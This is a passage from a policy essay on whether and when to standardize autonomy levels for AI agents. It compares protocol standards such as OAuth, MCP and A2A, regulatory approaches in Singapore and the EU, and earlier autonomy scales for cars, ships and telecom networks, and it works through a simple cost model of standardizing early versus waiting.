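Fisher and Galluzzo also warn against relying too much on human approval. Attackers sometimes send someone so many login requests that the person accepts one just to make them stop. An agent that keeps asking for permission can train its user to click "allow" in the same way. Frequent approval needn't mean close supervision, as with the developer who runs 20 cautious agents. Fisher and Galluzzo mention approved "flight plans", in which a person agrees to a course of action in advance, as one way to reduce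 the number of requests.

### How an agent gets permission to act

Suppose an employee asks an agent to book a hotel in Denver for no more than $300 a night. With the standards that NIST is considering and some related ones, the booking could work like this:

1. The agent presents its own credential, so the booking service knows that it is dealing with the agent and not the employee.
2. The employee authorizes the agent through OAuth, a standard for giving one program limited access to an account on another. The agent receives a token, a digital pass that it shows with each request. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can add details to the pass, such as the $300 limit.
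3. The agent searches for rooms through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to use outside tools and data.
4. If the agent needs help from an airline's agent, it can use the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A). It reads the other agent's "card", which describes what that agent can do and how to reach it, and then hands over part of the job.
5. Each system records what the agent did and on whose authority.

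The same pass would work whether the agent booked the room immediately or asked the employee to confirm first. These standards therefore don't determine how autonomous the agent is, though they can limit the damage from its mistakes.

Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, also points out that knowing which software is making a request reveals very little about whether to allow it. An agent may create a second agent for part of the job, and it isn't obvious how much the hotel needs to know about either one. Flanagan worries most about privacy. If services can link an agent's requests to each other and to its user, they might learn that the user has a medical condition and is flying to a job interview that their employer doesn't know about.

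### Who is writing these standards

The IETF has separate groups for software identity and for OAuth. A third group, Web Bot Auth, is working on a way for automated visitors to prove their identity to websites. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes standards for the web, engineers from Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP, which would let a web page offer its functions to an agent as tools. They proposed it in a community group, whose drafts aren't official standards. Flanagan found less direct duplication between the IETF and W3C than one might expect.

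MCP and A2A belong to the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, set it up in December 2025. Anthropic contributed MCP, the payments company Block contributed a program for running agents, and OpenAI contributed a format for giving instructions to coding agents, as Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025) reports. Google's A2A joined in August 2026. By then the foundation had grown from fewer than 40 members to more than 250, according to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

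Mazin Gilbert is the foundation's executive director, and David Nalley of Amazon Web Services chairs its board. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) describes a technical committee with one seat for each of the eight top-tier members: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The foundation also has seven working groups, on subjects such as identity, security, commerce and regulation. None is devoted to autonomy levels, although the identity group is supposed to consider how agents can be autonomous while a person stays involved.

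The FIDO Alliance, an industry group known for replacing passwords with passkeys, started work on agents in April 2026. Members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair its agent authentication group, and members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group. The FIDO Alliance (2026) wants a shop to be able to check who authorized a purchase, under what conditions and up to what limit. Google and Mastercard have each contributed a design for this.

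The authentication group also plans to distinguish clearly between actions that a user initiates and actions that an agent initiates. This is a taxonomy of autonomy with only two categories. If banks and shops adopt it, they may use it far more often than any of the numbered scales.

### Why interfaces are easier to agree on

Engineers can usually find out quickly whether an interface works. If two agents both follow A2A, engineers can have one send the other a job and see whether it arrives. Checking whether both agents are at "Level 3" takes a panel of reviewers, who may disagree.

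A common protocol also saves work immediately. If a company has ten agents from different suppliers and every pair needs its own connection, engineers have to build 45 connections. With a common protocol, they adapt each of the ten agents once. A company gains much less from all ten suppliers defining Level 3 the same way, at least until a contract or a law depends on that definition.

An interface standard can also work when agents don't all support the same versions of it. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) says that the first stable version of A2A lets agents negotiate which version of the protocol to use. Two editions of an autonomy scale can't be reconciled this way, because a buyer who wants a Level 3 agent needs to know which edition the seller means.

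A supplier also loses little when its competitors adopt the same protocol, and it may gain customers. Committees tend to move more slowly on autonomy levels, because shifting a boundary between levels can help one supplier at another's expense.

The record so far mostly fits this explanation. Google launched A2A in April 2025, and IBM merged a competing protocol into it that August. A2A's first stable version came out in March 2026, less than a year after the launch. OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete directly, also worked together on an extension that lets tools display forms and charts inside a chat, and launched it in January 2026, seven weeks after the foundation was formed.

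But these cases may make agreement look easier than it is. MCP and A2A each came from a single company, and others adopted them once they existed. Engineers had more trouble when they tried to define a new project together. In July 2026 the IETF held an exploratory session on forming a group for agent communication, according to the IETF's *Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto)*. In their slides, the organizers proposed a narrow scope that left identity and authorization to existing groups, and A2A and MCP to the Linux Foundation.

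Forkast reports that participants favored creating the group by 154 to 51 but rejected its proposed scope by 124 to 38. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, one person asked what gap the group would fill, and another suggested that what people were calling fragmentation might just be early experimentation. Someone could make the same objection to standardizing autonomy levels now, so interface standards face the same timing problem.

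### Singapore and the European Union

Some governments refer to autonomy in their rules without dividing it into numbered levels. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework treats an agent's autonomy as one of several factors that affect risk. An agent counts as more autonomous if it uses its own judgment than if it follows a detailed procedure. Under the framework, companies should also consider what data and outside systems the agent can reach, whether it can change things or only read them, and whether anyone can undo its actions.

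Two hypothetical agents show why the other factors matter:

| Factor | Agent that researches competitors | Agent that pays invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Chooses its own sources and methods | Follows a fixed procedure |
| Access | Public websites | The company's bank account |
| Type of action | Reads only | Moves money |
| Can someone undo a mistake? | Usually, by correcting the research | Sometimes not |

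The research agent is more autonomous, but most companies would rightly worry more about the other agent. Singapore's framework lets them do so without first assigning either one an autonomy level. It also recommends human approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. The disadvantage is that two companies could weigh the same factors differently and reach different conclusions about the same agent.

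The EU AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The Act's introductory text explains autonomy as some degree of independence from human involvement, but the definition does not specify how many levels there are or where each begins. The phrase mainly helps determine which systems the law covers. Almost any degree of independence meets this part of the definition, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude only systems that depend entirely on manual human control.

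The Act also refers to autonomy in its rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Human oversight of these systems must be appropriate to their risks, level of autonomy and context of use, but the Act provides no way to measure the level of autonomy. Companies could turn to the table in ISO/IEC 22989, although ISO uses "autonomy" in a much narrower sense than the Act does.

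An employer might argue that its screening system has low autonomy because a recruiter approves every rejection. An inspector might find that the recruiter approves 400 rejections an hour and conclude that the system is in effect deciding alone. The Act's flexible wording lets the inspector consider how the system is used in practice, which a fixed level based on the system's design might not. But the employer would have struggled to predict the inspector's conclusion.

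### What 25 organizations told the OECD

Organizations have also limited their agents without a common scale. *Putting agentic AI systems to work* (Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama, 2026), an OECD working paper, draws on interviews with practitioners in 25 organizations across 11 countries, including AI developers, businesses, public agencies and universities. None of the organizations reported giving agents unrestricted autonomy. They mostly used agents for structured tasks where they could check the results and where mistakes had limited consequences or could be reversed. Many had set checkpoints where the agent must stop until a person reviews or approves its work.

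These organizations were already doing roughly what Singapore recommends. They decided how much freedom to give an agent based on whether they could tolerate or undo a mistake.

The sample is small, and Rendtorff-Smith and Harayama call the working paper an "illustrative snapshot". Even if the 25 had been chosen at random, finding none with unrestricted agents would be consistent with a true share as high as 11%, at 95% confidence. The interviewees also described their own organizations, and few would want to tell the OECD that their agents run without controls. The paper uses "agentic AI" mainly for systems of several coordinated agents, so the results may not apply to a single coding assistant.

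A very loose limit is also enough to keep an agent's autonomy from counting as "unrestricted." A company that let its agents do anything except pay more than $1 million could truthfully report that their autonomy was restricted. With a shared scale, the researchers could have reported how many organizations were at each level, which would have been much more informative than reporting that none allowed unrestricted autonomy.

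### Rules without a scale

The argument for regulating permissions and actions directly is that software can enforce such rules. A bank doesn't need to know an agent's autonomy level to refuse any payment above $5,000 that lacks a person's approval. The bank can also change one limit without regrading the agent, as with China's three kinds of decision.

Permissions are harder to write when nobody knows what an agent will need to do. Booth and colleagues ask how a company can give an agent only the access it needs if its actions aren't fully predictable. They also ask what happens when an agent combines data from several sources. An agent with permission to read both a list of sick days and a list of project teams might work out which manager's staff are ill from stress, even though neither permission was wrong by itself. An autonomy level wouldn't prevent this either, since it contains even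 less information about what the agent can access.

The stronger objection is that permissions are hard to compare. A buyer choosing between two invoice agents might receive two lists of 80 permissions, each with its own names and categories. A small business probably wouldn't read either list. A regulator trying to count the companies that let agents spend money unsupervised would have the same difficulty, because every company would describe its arrangements differently.

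Suppliers would then set many of the terms through their default settings. They decide which actions are important enough to need approval, and many customers keep the defaults, as new users of Claude Code mostly did with its approval prompts. If the largest suppliers choose similar defaults, these could become the standard without public discussion.

Protocols can have a similar effect through the information they carry. An A2A card describes what an agent can do, so buyers who compare agents by their cards may learn a lot about capability and nothing about when each agent stops to ask for input. Several companies with seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee sell agents. The foundation has also admitted associate members such as Stanford University and the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, but they don't have seats on that committee.

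Suppliers could make their products easier to compare by answering the same short list of questions, such as whether the agent asks before it spends money, deletes a file, sends a message outside the company or changes its own permissions. A buyer could compare the answers in a minute, and nobody would have to combine them into a level. But the suppliers would still have to agree on what counts as asking, which China's policy also leaves open by using the word "authorization".

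## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares six groups of autonomy scales, which have a longer record than permission rules and protocols for AI agents. Those rules and protocols are too new for anyone to know how well they will work over time.

| Field | Who wrote the scale | Technology at the time | Dimensions | Legal force | Revisions | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
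| Driving | SAE, starting from German legal categories | Hardly any cars fit the upper levels | Two, merged: division of work and operating domain | None by itself, but regulators cite it | Four since 2014, all with six levels | The common reference |
| Military robots | Researchers at MIT, the US Air Force and NIST | Mostly remote control | One to three | None | New scales instead of new editions | The Pentagon's advisers rejected levels in 2012 |
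| Ships | IMO | Early trials | Two, merged: who controls the ship and whether anyone is aboard | None | None | Left out of the 2026 safety code |
| Telecom networks | TM Forum | Mature networks, few automated decisions | Five activities, merged | None | Update under way in late 2025 | Public targets and validated scores |
| Chinese AI devices | National technical committees | L1 to L3 devices on sale | Five abilities, merged | Guidance only | First edition, revisions planned | 66 devices certified at L3 |
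| AI agents | ISO, researchers, vendors | Products change within months | One to eight | None yet | Mostly rival scales | No common reference |

In most of these fields, people came to treat descriptive levels as goals to reach in order. Sheridan's levels described how a person and a machine were sharing work at a given moment in a mission. The Defense Science Board found that the US armed services had turned them into development roadmaps, which led to brittle designs that needed extra staff. Telecom operators set Level 4 targets, and many people expected Level 3 cars to arrive before Level 4 taxis. Shipping fits this pattern least well. The IMO listed its degrees as non-hierarchical and used them to review treaties, and there is little sign of shipowners competing to reach Degree 4. Even so, Shahbakhsh (2026) argues in *Stop talking about degrees of autonomy* that a degree label makes autonomy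 look more fixed and hierarchical than it is.

Most binding rules use something simpler than the full scale, or something different. The American crash-reporting order treats Levels 3 to 5 as one class, British law has a single threshold, and IMO's code works function by function. *From driving automation systems to autonomous vehicles* (2021), however, calls J3016 a "de facto" standard that more and more legal frameworks apply. The Chinese device grades fit the pattern least, because the government plans to build them directly into a product catalogue.

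A scale is also easier to drop when little depends on it, as NHTSA and IMO found. No law relies on TM Forum's telecom levels, but operators have announced targets and suppliers advertise their validations, so commercial promises can probably make a scale hard to drop even without a statute. Categories can also stay in use after they are abandoned. gCaptain, a shipping news site, describes IMO's new code as covering four degrees of autonomy, though the code doesn't define any.

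How long a scale stays useful may depend more on what it measures than on how mature the technology is when the scale is written, because a scale based on who takes over when the system fails goes out of date more slowly than one based on a list of abilities. SAE defined its upper levels before there were cars that met them, and those levels have lasted. The Chinese grades were introduced when the devices already existed, but they soon failed to distinguish between the leading phones.

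### Why famous cases mislead

These patterns come from well-known cases, which are a biased sample. QWERTY is famous because economists used it as an example of failure, and J3016 because it was adopted over other scales. *Architecting Safe Automated Driving with Legacy Platforms* (2020) mentions the German and NHTSA scales only as earlier attempts that SAE's scale replaced. Someone looking only at the scale in use today would count one early success and miss the two that were replaced.

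The error could be large. Suppose 10 of 100 early scales do real harm, and writers discuss half of the harmful ones but only a tenth of the others. Readers would hear about 5 harmful scales and 9 others, and would estimate the rate of harm at 36% instead of 10%. The bias could also run the other way if organizations mostly publicize their successes.

Choi (1994) identifies another difficulty in *Standardization and Experimentation*, an economic model of when to standardize. If everyone adopts the same technology, nobody learns what the alternative was worth. Choi suggests that this may be why people associate standardization with success. We can't know whether drivers would be safer if NHTSA's scale had become the standard.

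The cases aren't independent either. TM Forum, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, and Zhu and colleagues all adapted SAE's J3016 levels, so a flaw in those levels could show up in several rows of the table. Zhu and colleagues present J3016 as the solution to a similar confusion over the term "self-driving", but product names were still misleading drivers years after it came out. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* cites J3016 to show that such scales can anchor regulation and industry practice. J3016 does show that this is possible, but it is the most successful example, so it may not be typical.

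These cases seem to be the best evidence available on when to standardize. According to *Impact of Industry Conditions on Innovation*, the harms of standardizing too early or too late are well known, but researchers haven't systematically studied how timing affects innovation. The cases can therefore show how an early scale might go wrong, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens.

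### How far the driving analogy goes

A driving feature has one task, and its designers can describe where it works in terms of roads, speeds and weather. An agent might summarize a contract in the morning and pay an invoice in the afternoon. If the agent has ten tools, and its owner can allow, forbid or require approval for each, there are 59,049 (3^10) possible settings.

The model behind the agent can change too. Of the 30 products that Staufer and colleagues examined, nine let the user choose among models from different companies, and 20 could connect to outside tools through MCP. A customer could replace the model and add tools in an afternoon without telling the developer. Carmakers also send out software updates, but a car's owner can't normally switch to another company's driving system.

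The products are also new. Of the same 30 agents, 24 came out or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. SAE published its last two editions of J3016 in April 2021 and September 2026, so if a committee had worked at that pace, all 24 of those releases and updates could have fallen between two editions of its standard.

It is also unclear who would assign an agent's level. Under J3016, the manufacturer assigns a driving feature's level because it knows what it designed the feature to do. Staufer and colleagues describe a deployed business agent as jointly produced by a platform and its customer. Neither knows as much about the agent as a carmaker knows about its feature, because the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the underlying model.

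*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) adapts the driving levels to companies' information systems and warns that the conversion "is not mechanical". It replaces the operating domain with the domain in which a policy is valid, and a car's minimal risk condition with a rollback to a stable state. At its Level 3, a system can carry out acts of low or moderate criticality without continuous supervision, and at Level 4 it can also carry out highly critical ones within a bounded domain.

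Rollback works well for a bad edit to a customer database if somebody kept a copy, but not for an email a client has read or a payment a thief has withdrawn. Stopping can do damage too. A car stopped on the shoulder is usually fairly safe, but an agent that stops halfway through moving records between two systems may leave errors in both.

Some of SAE's vocabulary still works well for AI agents. IMO's code for autonomous ships defines an "operational design domain" and a "fallback state" without numbered levels, and both ideas make sense for agents.

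One of J3016's weaknesses also applies to AI agents. *Unsafe At Any Level* (2020) objects that a car can have features at several levels, which gives the driver more states to keep track of. Staufer and colleagues see a similar problem in ChatGPT Agent, where the same chat window can answer a question or take action on a website. Users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

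### Fixing now or waiting

The choice between an early standard and a later one depends heavily on how hard it is to revise a standard. In an example with invented numbers, people use a shared scale for agents over ten years. The scale is worth 10 units a year to its users as a group if its categories are sound, but leaves them worse off by 5 units a year if the categories are unsound, because it then sorts agents wrongly. A scale adopted today has an even chance of being sound. After two years people learn whether it is, and any replacement they need will be sound with probability 0.6.

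If a committee fixes the scale now and can never change it, the expected value is:

10 × (0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 5) = 10 × 2.5 = 25

If everyone waits, the first two years yield nothing. In half of cases the original scale turns out to be sound and yields 8 × 10 = 80 over the remaining eight years. In the other half people adopt the replacement, which is worth 8 × (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 5) = 32 on average. Waiting is therefore worth:

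0.5 × 80 + 0.5 × 32 = 56

The committee could also fix the scale now and replace it after two years if it proves unsound. The first two years are then worth 2 × 2.5 = 5. The other eight are worth the same 56 as before, minus an even chance of paying the cost of revision, R:

5 + 56 − R/2 = 61 − R/2

Fixing the scale now and replacing it if it proves unsound is better than waiting only if R is less than 10, which is one year's benefit from a sound scale. Waiting gives up an expected gain of 5, while fixing the scale now carries a 50% chance of incurring R. The quality of the replacement doesn't affect this comparison, because both plans would use the same one. If R is more than 72, keeping the unsound scale is better than replacing it, and fixing the scale now is again worth only 25.

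The threshold depends heavily on how confident the committee is that the first scale is sound. At 60% confidence, standardizing now is better whenever R is below 20, but at 40%, R has to be below about 3.3.

People might also learn very little by waiting. In Choi's model, users discover what a technology is worth only by using it. If that is true of autonomy levels, a committee that waits two years still faces even odds, and it learns the answer only after two more years of use. Waiting is then worth 47 − R/2, which is 14 less than fixing the levels now.

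Suppose instead that a fifth of companies try the scale for two years, get a fifth of the benefit, and learn enough to show every company whether the scale is sound. If it is unsound, only the companies in the trial have to switch, at a fifth of the cost. The trial is worth 57 − R/10.

| Plan | R = 4 | R = 10 | R = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fix now, replace if unsound | 59 | 56 | 46 |
| Wait two years, if people can learn without using the scale | 56 | 56 | 56 |
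| Wait two years, if people learn only through use | 45 | 42 | 32 |
| Two-year trial with a fifth of companies | 56.6 | 56 | 54 |

When a standard is hard to revise and people learn only through use, the trial is the best plan. The IMO did something similar for ships by making its code voluntary for several years.

But a trial is this useful only if it records incidents and how often users stop or correct an agent. Lassiter and Bent note that most evaluations of agents' autonomy rely on capability benchmarks. Two years of such scores would be little help in judging whether the levels predict accidents or how closely people supervise agents.

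The calculation may also understate the harm of waiting, because it assigns those two years a value of zero. IACS argues that without specific requirements for autonomous ships' hardware and software, nobody can clearly define how to verify them. If the same is true of agents, waiting does harm because it delays a clear definition of how to verify them.

Companies could instead try several scales at once, as they are more or less doing now. Choi's model shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a hospital group tries scale A and an insurer tries scale B, and A turns out to be worth 6 to either of them and B worth 5. Each would gain another 2 if both used the same scale, and switching costs 4. The insurer would get 6 + 2 − 4 = 4 by moving to A, which is less than the 5 it gets from B, so it keeps B. Together they get 11, but they would have got 12 if the insurer had switched.

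Because the insurer ignores the hospital group's gain, the market converges on one scale too rarely after such experiments. To avoid being stuck with different scales, companies that foresee this may agree on a common one too early. A formal standards body could help by letting them experiment first and then organizing the switch to a common scale.

Choi also finds that experiments are worth more when the options are unlikely to succeed or fail together. Two adaptations of the driving levels would probably share the same faults, so companies would learn more by comparing one of them with the user roles of Feng and colleagues.

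### Keeping a standard revisable

A committee can write a standard so that revising it causes less disruption. The simplest way is to date each edition. A contract that names the 2026 edition keeps its meaning when the 2028 edition comes out, so nobody has to regrade an agent immediately.

Old editions can stay in use too long, however. *AutoRally An open platform for aggressive autonomous driving* (2018) reproduced J3016's levels with the term "driving modes", which SAE had replaced in 2016. Open Road Law Blog's *SAE updates J3016 standard for automated driving systems with more clarity* (2021) reports that the 2021 edition "cancels and supersedes" the 2018 one, but SAE can't change other bodies' regulations that cite an older edition. In late 2020, California's testing rules still relied on the 2016 edition, two years after SAE had replaced it.

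If a scale expires after three years unless the committee renews it, the people who want to keep it have to make their case. But if the committee misses the deadline, contracts and test laboratories are left without a current scale. IMO's target for a mandatory ship code has already moved from 2028 to 2030, and IMO's report on its May 2026 meeting records one view that the new date shouldn't take precedence over the quality of the rules.

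A standards body can also mark a document as provisional without setting an end date. ISO (2022) published its vocabulary for autonomous ships as a technical specification instead of an international standard because it expected the field to keep developing for many years. This lets people agree on terms before the technology settles, but a provisional document can stay in use for a long time. ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the joint version of J3016, also ranks below an international standard, and ISO did not mark it for revision until October 2025, more than four years after publication.

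Leaving the top of a scale undefined, as the Chinese drafters did with L4, lets a committee add a level later without renumbering the rest. But this doesn't help if the missing category belongs between Levels 2 and 3, and it works only if somebody defines the top level in time. Leitech worries that the Chinese grades would become a barrier to new kinds of products if the drafters updated them only once every five years.

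Profiles allow smaller corrections than a single scale. In *The Real Options Approach to Standardization*, Gaynor and Bradner (2001) treat the freedom to change a standard later as having measurable value. They argue that this value is higher for a modular standard because people can replace one module without changing the others. If regrading every agent on a single scale takes 10 units of work, and a profile divides that work equally among five separate scores, correcting one score takes only 2 units. However, the choice of the five dimensions is harder to undo, and busy buyers may average the scores into one number.

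Legislators can leave autonomy levels out of the law. A statute could require a person to approve any irreversible payment above a certain sum, without mentioning Level 3. A committee could then redefine Level 3 without changing anyone's legal duties.

Such laws also need clear definitions. Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, examined a late draft of IMO's code and found an apparent contradiction. An autonomous function works without human intervention, but the code also requires human oversight and control, so it is doubtful whether any function could be fully autonomous. This may be less serious than it seems, since an officer can watch software steer without touching the controls. But a shipowner and an inspector could still disagree about when watching becomes intervening. A law that lists functions can also omit one. The statute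 on payments, for example, wouldn't stop an agent from losing the same amount by signing a bad contract.
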